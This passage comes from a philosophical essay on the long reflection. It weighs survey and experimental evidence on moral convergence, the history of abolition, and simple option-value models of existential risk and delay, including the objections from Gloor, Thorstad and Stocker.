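Philosophers moved slightly towards realism, but not towards any one moral theory. The chance that two respondents picked at random would choose the same one of the three theories fell from about 16 percent in 2009 to about 13 percent in 2020. Some of this fall may be due to the questionnaire, which made it easier in 2020 to endorse several answers. Parfit might have welcomed the rise in "other" responses if it meant that more philosophers were combining the three traditions, but the category also includes people who skipped the question.

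Philosophers who answered both surveys mostly kept their opinions. Among them, support for consequentialism fell the most, from 29.4 to 23.7 percent, while support for virtue ethics rose from 16.0 to 18.7 percent.

Philosophers agree far more on some practical questions. In 2020, 82 percent said abortion in the first three months is normally permissible, and 13 percent said it is not. But philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to call it permissible (the correlation was −0.65), and 67 percent of respondents were atheists. So the agreement may reflect philosophers' views about God more than progress in ethics. Parfit, who thought religion had held moral reasoning back, would still have seen the agreement as progress. A Catholic philosopher could reply that the profession has attracted people already inclined to disagree with her.

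The surveys suggest that moral philosophy as universities now practise it does not produce agreement quickly. They are much weaker evidence about the long run, because they cover only eleven years, about a thousandth of the time that MacAskill's 10 billion debaters would have, and because most respondents worked in one philosophical tradition and in English-speaking countries.

### Does training make moral judgement more stable?

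Philosophers often test moral theories against their intuitions about cases. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can change ordinary people's intuitions, and many philosophers replied that trained experts would do better, which is known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* observes that this defence was always easy to test, since experimenters could give philosophers the same cases.

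Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this by changing the order of the cases. They found that order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also seemed to affect whether the philosophers accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than as a side effect of helping them. Of the philosophers who had just read the cases in one order, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read them in another.

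Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. Their study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem in random order and rated what the agent did from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one other person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path or, for half of the participants, by dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor.

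Participants rated the diversion 3.2 on average if they read about it first, and 4.2 if they had just read about someone being pushed or dropped. Of those who read the pushing version, 24 percent gave both acts the same rating when the diversion came first, and 45 percent when the push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Professors who specialised in ethics gave the two acts the same rating 26 percent of the time in one order and 56 percent in the other.

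Wording also affected the philosophers' choices. In one type of case, a disease is about to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and another is a gamble that has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the outcomes were described as people saved, 32 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79 percent when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

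The experimenters told half the participants to think about other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the cases, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much.

Not every order effect is obviously a mistake. Someone who has just decided that it is wrong to push a man to his death may reasonably become more worried about diverting a boxcar onto someone. A person who read the cases in the other order might want to change her first answer, but the experiment did not allow this. The second study offers some support for this interpretation. After reading both cases, 59 percent of the philosophers who started with the diversion endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62 percent of those who started with the push or the drop. The difference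 was not significant, so the earlier finding about principles did not replicate. The effect of wording is much harder to defend, since the two descriptions of the disease report the same outcomes.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey found a similar order effect for the trolley problem. Of the philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge, 84 percent would divert the trolley if asked about diverting it first, but only 67 percent if asked about the footbridge first. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear effect for any, so the trolley problem may be unusual. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists for five well-known biases and found that they showed some of them, but on some they did slightly better than people without training.

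These experiments count against treating a philosopher's first reaction to a case as a reliable measurement. They show little about what philosophers would think after a thousand years, or even a week's discussion, because even the participants who thought longest typically spent only a minute or two on each case. But they do make it more plausible that people's final views could depend on which arguments they hear first. The organisers of a long reflection could test this by giving separate groups the same arguments in different orders and comparing their conclusions.

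### Discussion among the public

Most people who took part in a long reflection would not be philosophers, and they would talk to each other. In experiments, group discussion has sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it, depending mainly on who was in the group.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a treaty on climate change in small groups, each drawn from a single city. Members of each group agreed more after talking. But the Boulder groups had become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so people from the two cities disagreed more than before. Someone who studied only one city would have concluded that discussion leads to consensus.

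James Fishkin and his colleagues got a different result in 2019 from a more carefully designed experiment called America in One Room. They invited a representative sample of 523 registered voters to spend a long weekend near Dallas, where they read balanced briefings, questioned experts from both sides, and talked in mixed groups with moderators. A separate group answered the same questions without attending. The people who attended moved closer together on many of the issues that had most divided the parties. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 percent to about 40. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60 percent to about 20.

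These were disputes about policy, and the participants may have changed their minds about the policies' consequences rather than about what is valuable. Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring moral disagreement. They asked more than 3,000 people at one live event, and several hundred at another, to judge how acceptable various controversial acts were. The participants then tried to agree on an answer in groups of three. The groups that succeeded often included a confident moderate and people with extreme views who were not very sure of them. The moderate had the most influence on the group's answer.

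This is encouraging for anyone who wants compromise, but it is weak evidence that discussion leads to the truth. A confident moderate in 1750 might have thought that slave owners should be kinder without thinking that slavery should end. The experiments show that mixed groups with good information can move closer together within days, which is more than many people expect. They do not show whether the groups would keep moving closer, or whether people who were certain of their extreme views would ever join them.

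### The World Values Survey

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has collected views on family, religion, politics and morality from people in 105 countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite it as evidence that values are changing in similar ways across countries. As countries industrialise, their people tend to move from traditional to secular values. As countries grow richer still, people tend to care less about survival and more about expressing themselves. Even most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

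In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the same survey to test whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They studied 40 questions that the survey had asked in every round from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and most on those about tolerance and obedience. For example, it grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

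The two findings are compatible, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. On other questions, countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first survey in each country and the latest round, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

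Someone who expects convergence can answer that Western countries started first. Suppose two countries both score 0.3, and one rises to 0.9 over forty years while the other stays put. If the second then rises to 0.9 too, the gap will grow to 0.6 and then close, but a survey of the first forty years would show only divergence. The gaps between countries do seem to have grown more slowly since the 2000s. But if greater wealth were enough to make countries' values converge, Hong Kong should have kept pace with Canada, since income per person roughly doubled in both. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike while regions moved apart, which would be surprising if all countries were moving toward the same values at different speeds.

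These surveys show that four decades of growing trade, travel and communication were not enough to bring the world's moral attitudes together, so a long reflection could not rely on contact alone to produce agreement. They cannot show what careful thought would do, because nobody asked the respondents to reflect and each round interviewed different people.

### Why slavery ended

The abolition of slavery is the most commonly cited example of moral progress. In 1780 slavery was legal in almost every European colony in the Americas, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country there to abolish it. If better arguments changed people's minds, abolition would be the best evidence so far of what moral reflection can do.

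Some people clearly opposed slavery for moral reasons. In 1742 a young Quaker in New Jersey named John Woolman wrote out a bill of sale for a black woman because his employer told him to. It troubled him so much that he immediately said he thought slavery inconsistent with Christianity. The next time someone asked him to write a bill of sale for a slave, he refused, and he spent much of his life travelling to persuade other Quakers to free their slaves. By 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia were expelling members who refused to do so. In 1792 some 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and very few of them stood to gain anything from ending it.

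The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic interests mattered more. He thought Britain turned against slavery when the sugar colonies of the West Indies were in decline and its manufacturers no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Britain banned the trade in 1807, so Britain acted against its economic interests. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. They attributed the campaign largely to religious reformers who held the balance of power in Parliament. Economic self-interest does not seem to explain why Britain began the campaign, although it may help explain why an industrial country could afford one.

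Force also did much to end slavery. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded Haiti in 1804. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many other countries gave up slavery or the slave trade because Britain pressured them. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours to seize slave ships. In the United States it took a civil war to free about four million people.

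Argument therefore seems to have been essential in Britain but far from sufficient elsewhere. It persuaded enough people in Britain, a powerful country that then used its navy against governments that had not been persuaded. Later generations in those countries grew up without slavery and came to think it wrong, but many of their ancestors had given it up for other reasons.

Philosophers who agree that abolition was progress still disagree about what kind of progress it was. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extended moral concern to those they had excluded. They think human morality evolved to be flexible, so that people tend to care only about their own group when they face disease, violence or competition from strangers, but can come to care about everyone when they feel secure. If Buchanan and Powell are right, arguments against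 slavery were most likely to succeed among people who were already fairly safe, and a society that becomes frightened may lose the progress it has made. This gives some support to Ord's plan to make humanity safe before it reflects, but it also means that the results of reflection might not survive a later crisis.

Philip Kitcher thinks people invented ethics to deal with the problems of living together. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he looks at what early opponents of slavery wrote, including Woolman, and finds people who began to respond to the suffering of those around them. He finds no moment at which they seem to have detected a moral fact that others had missed. For Kitcher, people make moral progress when they get better at solving the problems of living together, much as engineers can improve an engine without approaching a perfect engine that already exists. He would call a moral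 claim true if people would go on accepting it however much further progress they made. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he adds that societies have mostly progressed by accident, and could do better by deliberately listening to people who complain that the present rules harm them.

A realist can accept most of this history. Woolman may have recognised that slavery was wrong by responding to the woman's suffering, much as someone may recognise that a friend is unhappy without being able to say how. Abolition would be stronger evidence for realism if many societies had reached it independently, as astronomers in different places worked out how to predict eclipses. One possible example is the Chinese emperor Wang Mang's ban on buying and selling slaves in AD 9, but he withdrew it within three years. Slaves rebelled in many ancient societies, but as far as historians can tell, most of the rebels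 wanted to free themselves rather than abolish slavery. The movement that ended legal slavery spread largely from one part of the world, so it is hard to know whether it would have arisen elsewhere.

### Three cautions about moral progress

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not deny that there has been moral progress, but they give reasons not to expect it to continue until everyone reaches the right view. One is that people judge progress by the values they have ended up with. Another is that the spread of liberal values can be explained in ways that give little reason to expect further progress. These values may have spread through luck. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Liberal societies may also have prospered because their values suit an industrial economy, in which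 case the trend could end when the economy changes. Or governments and peoples may have conformed to each other in order to trade and avoid war.

This argument is strongest against someone who cites the general rise of liberal values, and weaker against someone who can say why a particular change was an improvement. The case against slavery rests on what slavery did to people, and it would be just as good if the slave owners had won. But that is a moral argument, and it does not show that good moral arguments tend to win over time.

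People may also overestimate moral progress because they notice their own society's successes more readily than its failures. By the standards of total utilitarianism, the world has become worse in several ways. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Families have also become much smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States might now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian would count most of those missing lives as a great loss. Many people would count the smaller families as progress, since they reflect women's greater control over their own lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that all such examples are disputable, and think people with other moral views could draw up similar lists; a traditional Catholic's would probably include divorce.

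Their last caution is that the people who were wronged helped bring about past progress. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of their lives, and women and workers organised and went on strike. Kitcher's advice to listen to people's complaints works only if those harmed can complain. People kill around 200 million chickens a day, and if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this may be a moral catastrophe, but chickens can't argue their own case. People can still speak up for animals, as they did in 1822, and seeing an animal in distress can move people who have heard no argument.

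The interests of other beings could be harder to notice. Engineers might one day build digital minds that sincerely enjoy serving people and never object to it, and it could still be wrong to keep them as servants. People who never come into existence cannot protest either, although on many views in population ethics it would have been good to create them if their lives had been happy enough. People would have to answer questions like these without the kind of protest that helped to end slavery.

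## Existential security and the value of waiting

People who doubt that anyone yet knows how to treat digital minds, or whether it is good to create more happy lives, have a reason to delay irreversible decisions. The option value of a choice is the value of keeping it open until one knows more. Someone unsure whether to sell a house can rent it out for a year and sell it later, but if they sell it now they may never be able to buy it back. Nick Bostrom applied this idea to humanity in 2013, writing that if people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly".

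The argument for a long reflection has four premises:

1. People today may be badly wrong about what matters.
2. If humanity survives, later generations could find out more.
3. They would act on what they found out.
4. Waiting for them costs little compared with what is at stake.

One example shows how much the first premise could matter. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity settles space without changing much and takes animals along. This future came out good when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, because it contained so many contented people, but bad when they used the square root of that number, because it contained so many suffering wild animals. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth as much on the first method and a hundredth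 as much on the second. They had little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions. But if the choice between two such methods can decide whether settling space would be good or bad, it seems worth finding out which, if either, is right.

The historical record leaves it uncertain how far reflection improves moral views, though later generations could at least learn more about which animals suffer.

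### A simple model

Suppose humanity can either make an irreversible choice about its future now or reflect first. If it chooses now, it chooses well with probability *q*. Waiting succeeds only if humanity comes through the waiting period intact (probability *s*), the survivors act on what the inquiry found (*a*), and the findings are right (*r*). If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps going well, waiting succeeds with probability *s* × *a* × *r*, and it is the better choice when this is greater than *q*.

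Let *q* be 0.2, *a* 0.9 and *r* 0.5. If *s*, humanity's chance of surviving the wait, is 0.9, waiting succeeds with probability 0.405, about twice the probability for acting now. If *s* is only 0.3, waiting succeeds with probability 0.135, and humanity would do better to act at once, even though reflection would make its views much more reliable. The two options are equally good when *s* is about 0.44.

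These numbers are invented, but the model helps show what people disagree about. Someone who is already fairly sure how humanity should live might put *q* at 0.5. With the same *a* and *r*, waiting would succeed at most 45 percent of the time, so she would choose not to wait, however safe waiting was. The argument for waiting therefore works only on people who accept that they may well be wrong.

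The model also treats every outcome as a success or a failure. Bostrom once proposed that people who care equally about all times should aim only to reduce existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, replies that this would make sense if likely futures fell into two groups, one far better than the other. Suppose a civilisation that chose wrongly would still be half as good as the best one, while a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. If acting now carries no risk of catastrophe, it has an expected value of 0.6. Waiting has an expected value of about 0.65 when *s* is 0.9, but it beats acting now only if *s* is above about 0.83, because people should take less risk to avoid a mistaken choice when that choice would do less harm.

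### Why security comes first

The chance of surviving a wait depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe and the length of the wait. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. If the risk is 1 in a million, the chance is about 99 percent. With the same values of *a* and *r* as before, waiting succeeds about 17 percent of the time at the higher risk and 45 percent at the lower one. Acting now succeeds 20 percent of the time, so waiting is worthwhile only at the lower risk.

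How much yearly risk is acceptable depends on how long the reflection will last. MacAskill has also spoken of reflecting for a million years, and over that time a yearly risk of 1 in a million gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

Ord thinks the present risk is much higher, about one in six over this century. If it stayed at one in six every century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. This is why the proposal puts existential security before the reflection.

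A short reflection would need much less security. If a single century of thought were enough to raise *r* to 0.5, humanity could begin immediately, with a five in six chance of surviving and a 37.5 percent chance of succeeding. People who expect the inquiry to go quickly can therefore accept more danger. But a century might not be enough, and a longer period would also have to stay stable, which involves more than avoiding extinction.

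### What a delay would cost

A wait of 10,000 years would use up only one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, but in absolute terms it looks very expensive. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the group of galaxies around our own contains something like ten trillion stars, and that if ten billion people could live around each of them, every century of delay would cost about 10<sup>23</sup> lives. That is more than ten trillion lives a second. He called this loss astronomical waste. (EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never settling space at all.)

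Bostrom concluded that, for anyone who wants as much well-being as possible, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so it would be worth waiting 10 million years to reduce the risk of failure by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a 10,000-year reflection would mean about 10<sup>25</sup> fewer lives but would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than a thousandth of a percentage point.

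Delay also reduces the number of galaxies we could ever reach, because the universe is expanding. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" each year. *The Edges of Our Universe*, a later paper (Ord 2021), gives the physics. Nothing that leaves Earth today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Since a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion, which agrees with Ord's rounded figure. Of the 20 billion or so galaxies now within reach, about three move out of reach each year.

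At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would reduce what humanity could reach by one part in 500,000, and waiting a million years would reduce it by 0.02 percent. Waiting a billion years would be a serious loss, of about 20 percent. These estimates assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

If we subtract the lost time and the lost galaxies, the value of waiting 10,000 years in the first version of the model falls from 0.405 to about 0.404995. These losses therefore hardly affect the decision for someone who wants to fill the universe with good lives.

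Some people think we have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway, and that nobody is deprived of anything when a possible person is never born. Bostrom accepted that such people might care more about speed, because fast progress could save those alive today from dying of old age. They might object to a long wait if it kept people from technologies that could help them. MacAskill hopes that humanity would deal with poverty and other urgent problems before the reflection began, so the people who lived through it need not be badly off. Still, some of them would want to travel to the stars and would die before they were allowed to, and it would not comfort them that the delay was a tiny fraction of cosmic history.

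### Gloor's objection

The third premise is that later generations would act on what they found out. Lukas Gloor questions it in an essay that MichaelA quotes at length. Gloor considers moral views on which preventing bad things, such as suffering, is much more important than creating good ones. People with these views may fear that a civilisation spread across many galaxies would contain enormous suffering, so they may not prioritise saving humanity from extinction. Others tell them that they should, even if they give more hopeful moral views only a 1 to 20 percent chance of being right. If long reflection shows that preventing suffering matters most, these people say, our descendants can simply decide not to settle space.

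Gloor replies that people would have this option mainly in the futures where they need it least, because in the worst futures the people who would use it have no power. Descendants who would forgo settling space because of a moral argument would be thoughtful, modest and kind, and a world they ran would already have avoided most of the horrors.

Suppose careful and indifferent people are equally likely to end up in control. Settling space would cause 10 units of suffering under careful people and 100 under indifferent people, so the expected suffering is 55 units. If the careful people reflect and call off the settlement, it falls only to 50. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree with Gloor that the option value of preventing extinction is small for this reason, and add that indifferent or malicious rulers would make worse decisions than people could make today.

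Gloor thinks the argument from option value has some merit. Even after a long reflection, careful people could still reduce some remaining risk of terrible outcomes. They would also know more about the world, and might discover that doing nothing would be worse than we now suppose, for example because there was already great suffering elsewhere that they could relieve. And if many people came to hold a more hopeful moral view after reflecting, the future would probably be better by the standards of that view than it now appears. He thinks these points are important for someone who gives the hopeful views a reasonably large probability, but that a small probability is not enough to make preventing extinction the top priority.

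Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think that reducing the risk of extinction is good on most views that judge acts by their results. They argue that future people will probably value many things we value or are neutral about, and are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. They also think that working to prevent extinction tends to promote peace and cooperation between countries. These arguments do not depend on anyone later deciding to stop.

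Ord can also reply that his definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so humanity has not reached existential security if indifferent tyrants have taken permanent control. Gloor's objection is therefore stronger against people who only want to prevent extinction than against Ord. But existential security is much harder to achieve under Ord's definition, because humanity has to become safe from its own rulers as well as from pandemics and wars.

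In the model, Gloor's worry is that *a* may be low. If *s* is 0.9 and *a* is only 0.3, waiting succeeds with probability 0.135, the same as when the two values were reversed. Raising *s* from 0.9 to 1 would then add only 0.015, while raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.045. People could therefore do three times as much good by raising the chance that humanity listens to the results as by raising its chance of survival by the same amount. Gloor similarly says that improving the future humanity will have if it survives is probably at least as important as making sure that it survives.

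### Thorstad's challenge

Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think the risk is now very high. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher risk usually makes work to reduce it less valuable, though the opposite seems more natural.

He begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk per century is *r*, the future is worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, which is four centuries if the risk is 20 percent and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries (this one and the four expected to follow), so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1.8 percent adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of gaining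 fifty centuries, which is also worth a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth improves the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only one century.

The result is different if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it becomes powerful enough to destroy itself, and is safer afterwards if it survives. The table gives Thorstad's figures, in centuries of human life, for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent per century during the time of perils.

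| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Work to reduce existential risk has very great value only if the risk falls soon and then stays extremely low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense for her to do a great deal to survive until Monday. The other is in danger all year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

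Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they give few details on how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity between nations, for instance, might lead governments to consider everyone's safety, not just their own citizens'. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so unity would make existential risk less than seven times as important to their governments. Thorstad's upper limit is a twentyfold increase, for a country with 5 percent of the world's people. Even if unity also cut the risk itself twentyfold, from one in six to about 0.8 percent per century, humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be only about 43 percent. In the first version of the model above, waiting would then be very slightly worse than acting now.

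Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument for expecting existential risk to fall. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but points out that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while those who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Technology meant to make people safer can also be dangerous, since a machine that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to direct one at it.

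Thorstad also does not think that settling other planets would quickly make humanity safe. It would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. A group capable of killing everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars as well. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the time of perils, and he claims only that the arguments he considers are inconclusive.

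Another reply is that future centuries could be worth far more than this one. Thorstad tries a model in which the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries at today's value, which is still modest. But a contributor to the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that a civilisation that used much more of the sun's energy could produce over a billion times as much value per century as ours. The contributor adds that growth might be very fast before it levelled off. If every century after the twentieth is worth a billion of today's, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth more than a million of today's centuries, even if the risk stays at 20 percent for ever.

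This seems a good reply on behalf of people who want to settle space soon, but it does not help those who want a long reflection first, because they propose to put off much of that growth. If the valuable centuries began only after a hundred centuries of waiting, and the risk was still 20 percent per century, the chance of reaching them would be about one in five billion. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only about an eighth of a century. So even if Thorstad is wrong about the value of reducing risk in general, the case for a long reflection still depends on the risk falling.

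His models also show how valuable that fall would be. In the simplest one, permanently reducing existential risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent per century would raise the value of the future from four centuries to 999. Ord's first stage is meant to achieve a reduction of this kind, but Thorstad doubts that anyone knows how to do it.

### Moral inquiry as unfinished business

In the option-value argument, moral knowledge is useful only if people act on it. But some people may think it would be a shame if humanity died out before answering its deepest questions, regardless of what it would have done with the answers. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that extinction would be regrettable partly because it would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this idea.

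Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of making progress towards a goal. People can go on making art forever, but he thinks art has no goal to get closer to. Science has one, which is to understand nature. If humanity died out tomorrow, nobody would ever get closer to that goal. This would be a loss even if the extra knowledge would have made nobody happier, and even if there is nothing good about creating more happy people.

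Knutzen's example is science, and he does not think that moral goals can give us the same kind of reason to keep the human race going. We should make sure that everyone has enough to eat, but that is no reason for humanity to continue, because if there were no people, nobody would be hungry. This need not exclude the long reflection, since finding out what justice requires is different from making the world just. Knutzen counts knowledge among the goods that make life worth living, and someone could extend his view by saying that moral knowledge is one of the kinds most worth having. Parfit quoted a similar thought from Sidgwick, who listed moral progress with the sciences and the arts among the "ideal goods". Parfit added that if these goods matter most, it would be extremely bad for humanity to die out, because its highest achievements would come in future generations.

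The extension works best for a moral realist, who thinks there is an answer to find. If people's values are partly up to them, moral inquiry may be more like art, which can be worth continuing but cannot be finished. If the answer exists but no human could discover it, people could at most make progress by ruling out mistakes.

Knutzen's view might also make a long wait more attractive to the people who live through it. He imagines a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they die before it ends. Someone who spent her life on the reflection and died five thousand years before it finished could see herself as one of these runners. Her neighbour might have no interest in the reflection and want to leave for another star. The value of finishing the inquiry gives humanity a reason to survive and keep thinking, but it does not show that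 the neighbour should have to wait, unless his leaving would prevent the others from finishing.

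## Whether a long reflection could come before the decisions it is meant to make

The long reflection may face problems long before one person could spoil it for everyone else by leaving for another star. Humanity has to become safe first, and that could mean settling some of the questions that people wanted time to think about. Stocker raised this objection in August 2020, a few months after *The Precipice* came out. He also doubted that people could keep the reflection going for thousands of years.

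### The ordering objection

Stocker argues that people would probably need radically different political institutions, perhaps including a world government, to get existential risk low enough to begin the long reflection. They might also need to alter their own minds. If these changes were irreversible, as they could be, humanity would have made some of its most important permanent choices before reflecting on them.

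MacAskill suggested in 2018 that "intellectually augmented people" might do some of the reflecting. But whether people should alter their minds is one of the main questions they would have to reflect on, and people who had already altered theirs would probably approve. In the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill says that higher intelligence seems good on almost any moral view if everything else stays the same. However, a treatment that made people cleverer might also make them less fond of each other, and they might not object to that change once it had happened.

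The objection depends on which steps people could later undo. Most political systems in history have ended because the rulers died and their successors had other ideas, because foreigners invaded, or because new inventions changed how people lived. In his 2025 essays, MacAskill describes two kinds of mechanism that could make today's choices last, those that give people greater control over the future and those that reduce disruption. A dictator who had stopped ageing would have greater control because he would never need a successor. So would a dictator who built machines to enforce his laws after his death, or parents who could design their children to be content with the laws they inherit. A world state would face less disruption because it would have no foreign enemies, as would a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything it could.

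Some choices are physically irreversible, whatever the political circumstances. Nobody can recall a signal sent to another civilisation, and a ship that leaves at close to the speed of light will stay ahead of any ship that leaves later. A small ship carrying self-replicating machines could take over a distant star system and fortify it before anyone else arrived.

The citizens of a world government might vote to dissolve it, so it is not irreversible in this way. But if it became a tyranny, no free country would be left to oppose it or take in refugees.

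### The case of nuclear war

Stocker tests his objection on nuclear war because people understand the weapons well and the danger comes mainly from politics. He thinks eliminating the risk would require either a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

Governments have reduced the danger without either. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But the risk is far from eliminated, since 12,000 warheads could kill a very large number of people and any government that gave up its bombs could build more.

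But Ord asks only for the risk to be low, not for it to be eliminated. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that there is about a one in 1,000 chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe this century. (The chance of a nuclear war is much higher, but he thinks humanity would probably recover from one.) If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 10,000 years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for a million. So if Ord's guess is roughly right, a reflection of 10,000 years could perhaps begin with nuclear politics as they are, while a reflection of a million years would need the kind of change that Stocker describes.

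His objection is stronger when applied to engineered pandemics, which he mentions only in passing. Ord puts that risk at one in 30 this century. If it stayed at that level every century, humanity would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large industrial programme that satellites can see, but a small group might one day be able to make a deadly virus in an ordinary laboratory. To stop every such group, governments might have to watch every laboratory in the world.

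In a reply that Hanson quotes at length, Ord worries that a world run like one big country could increase existential risk, because it might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity could better achieve security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

This would leave many more choices open than a world state would, but the difficulty would remain. Any country can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, by giving three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A treaty that countries can leave is easy to undo, but it gives the other members little security because any country can leave. A treaty that nobody could ever leave would make everyone safer, but adopting it would mean making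 an irreversible political choice before the reflection began.

The ordering objection suggests that people need to do some of their moral thinking before they are safe, about the particular institutions they would use to become safe. They would have to do this thinking quickly, and without the protection that the long reflection was supposed to give them. The objection does not show that people should give up on reflecting, because if nobody plans the early decisions, governments and companies will still make them, and some may be just as permanent as planned ones.

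### The temptation to leave first

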